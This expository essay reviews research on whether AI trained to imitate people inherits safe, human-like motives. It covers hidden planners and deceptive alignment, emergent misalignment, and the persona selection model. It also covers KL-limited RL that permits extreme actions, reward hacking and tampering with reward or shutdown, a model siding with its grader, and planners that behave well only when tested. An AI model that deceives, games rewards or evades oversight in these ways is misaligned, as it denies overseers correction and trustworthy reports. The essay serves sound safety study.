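Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an imitator would become dangerous. According to one, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicting well requires deciding what to think about. The part of the model that makes these decisions pursues accuracy, and could become more accurate by taking over the world's resources. They answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends with the prediction. The simplest account of its situation is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to make plans involving the outside world.

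Yudkowsky has also argued that a model able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan, and could use that ability to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter answer that planning needs a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of their effects. A model predicting how someone would manufacture computers might work out which emails that person would send, but predicting the emails doesn't send them. If developers connect the model to an email account, it will send emails, but a good imitator will send the ones a person would.

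Another argument, attributed to Krueger, is that a model might learn the rule "achieve this as well as possible" because it is often simpler than "achieve this as a person would". But the model has to fit all of its data, and even very careful people don't take over the world to make sure they finish a task.

The hardest case to rule out is deceptive alignment, in which a planner imitates people during training to avoid being changed, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter doubt that a planner inside an imitator would come to believe it will still exist after the next training step. They also point out that the planner only ever approves the imitation during training. A fixed "yes" would do the same, so training should gradually repurpose that part of the network to improve predictions. They don't consider this conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

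These replies expose gaps in the arguments for a hidden planner, but they rely on hard-to-check judgements about what is simplest for a network to learn. They also apply only to imitation. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained for competence much more dangerous than imitators and want regulators to restrict them. Today's assistants are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't settle whether they are safe.

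### Knowing human concepts and caring about them

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect human data to provide little protection. On the book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, they accept that human data makes concepts such as kindness more prominent in a model, and that the model may even acquire drives loosely related to them. But they think a superintelligent system would have to care about these things in exactly the right way, which is very unlikely even with human data. They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to type the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still have almost no chance of typing even that first act.

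*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* says that a model can predict what an angry person will write without being angry, as an actress can play an angry character. The actress can draw on anger she has felt, but the paper says a language model can't.

Whether a model has a human motive or only performs it matters for safety only if the two lead to different behaviour. An insulting email does the same harm whether or not its writer felt angry. The difference is a concern in situations unlike those in the training data, where whatever produces the performance might lead the model to do something that a person with the real motive would not.

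In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that models learn concepts such as honesty before developers train them to be honest, which makes these concepts more likely to shape what the models pursue. Human evolution was different because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that could shape their motives in this way. Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat strange behaviour in AI models as evidence of alien motives should treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence against such motives.

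Even so, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of AI systems are, and will remain, somewhat alien. The larger disagreement is over how much this matters. If a system searches through every possible future for the one it values most, a small error in its values can lead to a terrible result. Odd motives are acceptable in a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, as long as it refuses whenever it has the opportunity. Similarly, an image classifier is useful even though it makes some mistakes no person would. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse power.

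### The persona selection model

In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training selects the Assistant from the characters a base model can simulate, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. This gives a more specific account of how human traits might reach an AI assistant. In a shorter statement, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

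The theory predicts that each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the answer it contains. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code for users who didn't ask for it, starts expressing a wish to harm people.

Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could do this. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a saboteur. If saboteurs write insecure code half the time and conscientious programmers 1% of the time, one insecure answer reduces the odds to about 2 to 1. A second makes a saboteur about 25 times as likely as a conscientious programmer. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might have supplied it, so the answers would be weak evidence of which one was writing. This fits the finding that models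 don't become broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues think real fine-tuning probably follows Bayes' rule less closely than this example does.

If the theory is right, dangerous behaviour in assistants should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. It should also reflect the AI characters in the training text, many of which are bad role models. When researchers started a Claude model's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data made assistants behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made them behave worse.

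Several later studies support parts of this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied patterns of network activity that correspond to character traits. When the researchers added patterns from early in pre-training to the finished assistant's activity, they could still change how strongly it showed those traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect the emotion in a text as accurately from a base model's internal activity as from an instruction-tuned model's. As Yudkowsky and Soares would point out, a network can represent an emotion without it affecting the network's behaviour, so this is weaker evidence.

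*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tried to build the desired character into the training data from the start. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training, so learning about a character was not enough to make the model act like it.

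Other evidence suggests that the Assistant character doesn't fully explain a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would do a task it usually preferred, and tails meant a harmful task it usually avoided. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually put the chances near 50–50. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to come from the user. Either its traits had spread to other characters, or post-training had given the network preferences that don't belong to any character.

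A system can also deceive users without simulating a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Neither character lies, so researchers who checked only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

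Later assistants may inherit part of their character from earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that training on an earlier model's answers teaches a new model to be the sort of entity that wrote them. It cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Traits that post-training introduced or exaggerated could therefore spread through data that developers chose for other reasons.

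### Close to people on average

RLHF penalises an assistant for moving away from its starting model, but if that model is an imitator, the penalty may not preserve the imitator's safety. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Hutter is also a coauthor, and the paper's conclusion is compatible with the argument about pure imitation.

Suppose people never take a certain extreme action, but an imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a new policy takes the action 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the imitator is only

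0.01 log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

Suppose a model trained to imitate people assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action that people never take. The model's KL divergence from people is then infinite. A policy that takes the action every time, however, has a KL divergence from the model of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Pure imitation would leave the probability at 1 in 1,000, whereas reinforcement learning raises it if the action earns a high reward.

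Such small probabilities are hard to eliminate in situations that no human has faced. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, then do whatever earns the most reward. This fits the records of human behavior as well as the hypothesis that people always behave normally, so a careful imitator can discount it only for being more complicated. If the extra condition takes 10 bits to describe, the discount is a factor of about 1,000, and a policy can act on the hypothesis for a total penalty of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. More data helps very slowly because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring, as the developers of self-driving cars have found.

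The proof concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They capped the model's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 per conversation.

With a divergence limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 usually judged the base model's conversations better than those of either trained version. The researchers estimate that a divergence of 10 is enough to imitate something that happens in one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering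 students with silence. The trained teacher therefore probably diverged more from real people than from the base model that imitated them.

Silence is a bad way to teach, but it is far from catastrophic. The experiment also doesn't confirm that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem's more alarming implications depend on. It does show that a total limit can allow a large change in behaviour. Once the teacher had switched to silence, staying silent used little of the limit, so lengthening the conversation without raising the limit gave no extra protection.

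Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible account of the demonstrators' behavior. When every action's probability is too low, the system asks a person for help. If the true account is among those it considers plausible, the system never takes an action that the demonstrators would never take. However, nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

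### People with great power

Even a model that imitates people faithfully needs examples of how people behave in its situation. Training data contains millions of ordinary conversations but few records of people who could do great harm without anyone stopping them. The mixture formula for imitation training implies that a model that recognises such a situation should draw mainly on the people who have been in it, such as absolute rulers, whose behaviour is less reassuring than the average person's. Nobody in the data has had the power of a superintelligent system, so the model might also draw on fiction about such systems.

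People often look for ways around rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking to companies exploiting loopholes in tax law. A model that imitates people could learn to look for loopholes without being rewarded for it. A more capable model could then find loopholes that people would miss.

### Training that rewards results

The more a developer rewards results, the less a model's resemblance to people protects against bad behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares an AI trained with rewards to a bear cub trained with fish. The cub does tricks for its trainer, but once it has grown up, it can take the fish. A capable AI that pursues reward might interfere with the computer that records the reward, then try to stop people from switching the AI off. This argument assumes that training produces a system that pursues reward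 in new situations. OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader, which suggests that this can happen to some degree, though the test on Olmo 3 did not find it.

Programs have learned chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, so a system can pursue goals without drawing on human characters. For language models, Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse characters learned in pre-training where it can, because adapting an existing ability is easier than learning a new one. They think this could change if post-training grows much larger or covers tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Post-training expanded substantially during 2025, but they did not find that their theory became any worse at predicting how assistants behave.

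### Observations that would favour each side

The persona selection model would gain support if failures in more capable systems continued to look like the faults of people or fictional characters. Carlsmith judged that the worrying cases known at the time mostly involved understandable aims, such as completing a task or staying in operation. The opposing view would gain support if a system persistently pursued a goal that didn't make sense for any character in its training data, especially if it kept that goal while simulating very different characters.

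Researchers could also save copies of a model as training on results increases, and test whether trait patterns from early pre-training still change its behaviour. If these patterns steadily lost their effect, the human characters would be losing their influence. The coin test could show whether the model's preferences spread further into text that the Assistant isn't writing, but this test alone couldn't distinguish leaked traits from preferences that belong to no character.

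Researchers could look for a planner with its own goal by asking a model to imitate a weak chess player and varying what the model gains by winning. A model that plans only as the player would should keep making the player's mistakes. If it played better whenever winning would serve some other aim, its imitation would depend on that aim. Researchers could test the danger from unfamiliar situations by measuring how much probability base models assign to extreme actions in invented emergencies, and whether that probability falls as the models improve.

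Good behaviour in such tests would be evidence against a crude alien drive, because such a drive should sometimes affect the model's behaviour. It would be much weaker evidence against a planner that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. To look for such a planner, researchers would have to examine the inside of the network. Marks and colleagues expect this to remain possible, because a deceptive assistant should reuse patterns that the base model learned from deceptive people. But they warn that patterns learned from human text may also be the easiest to recognise, so researchers could find many of them and still miss a goal that came from another source.
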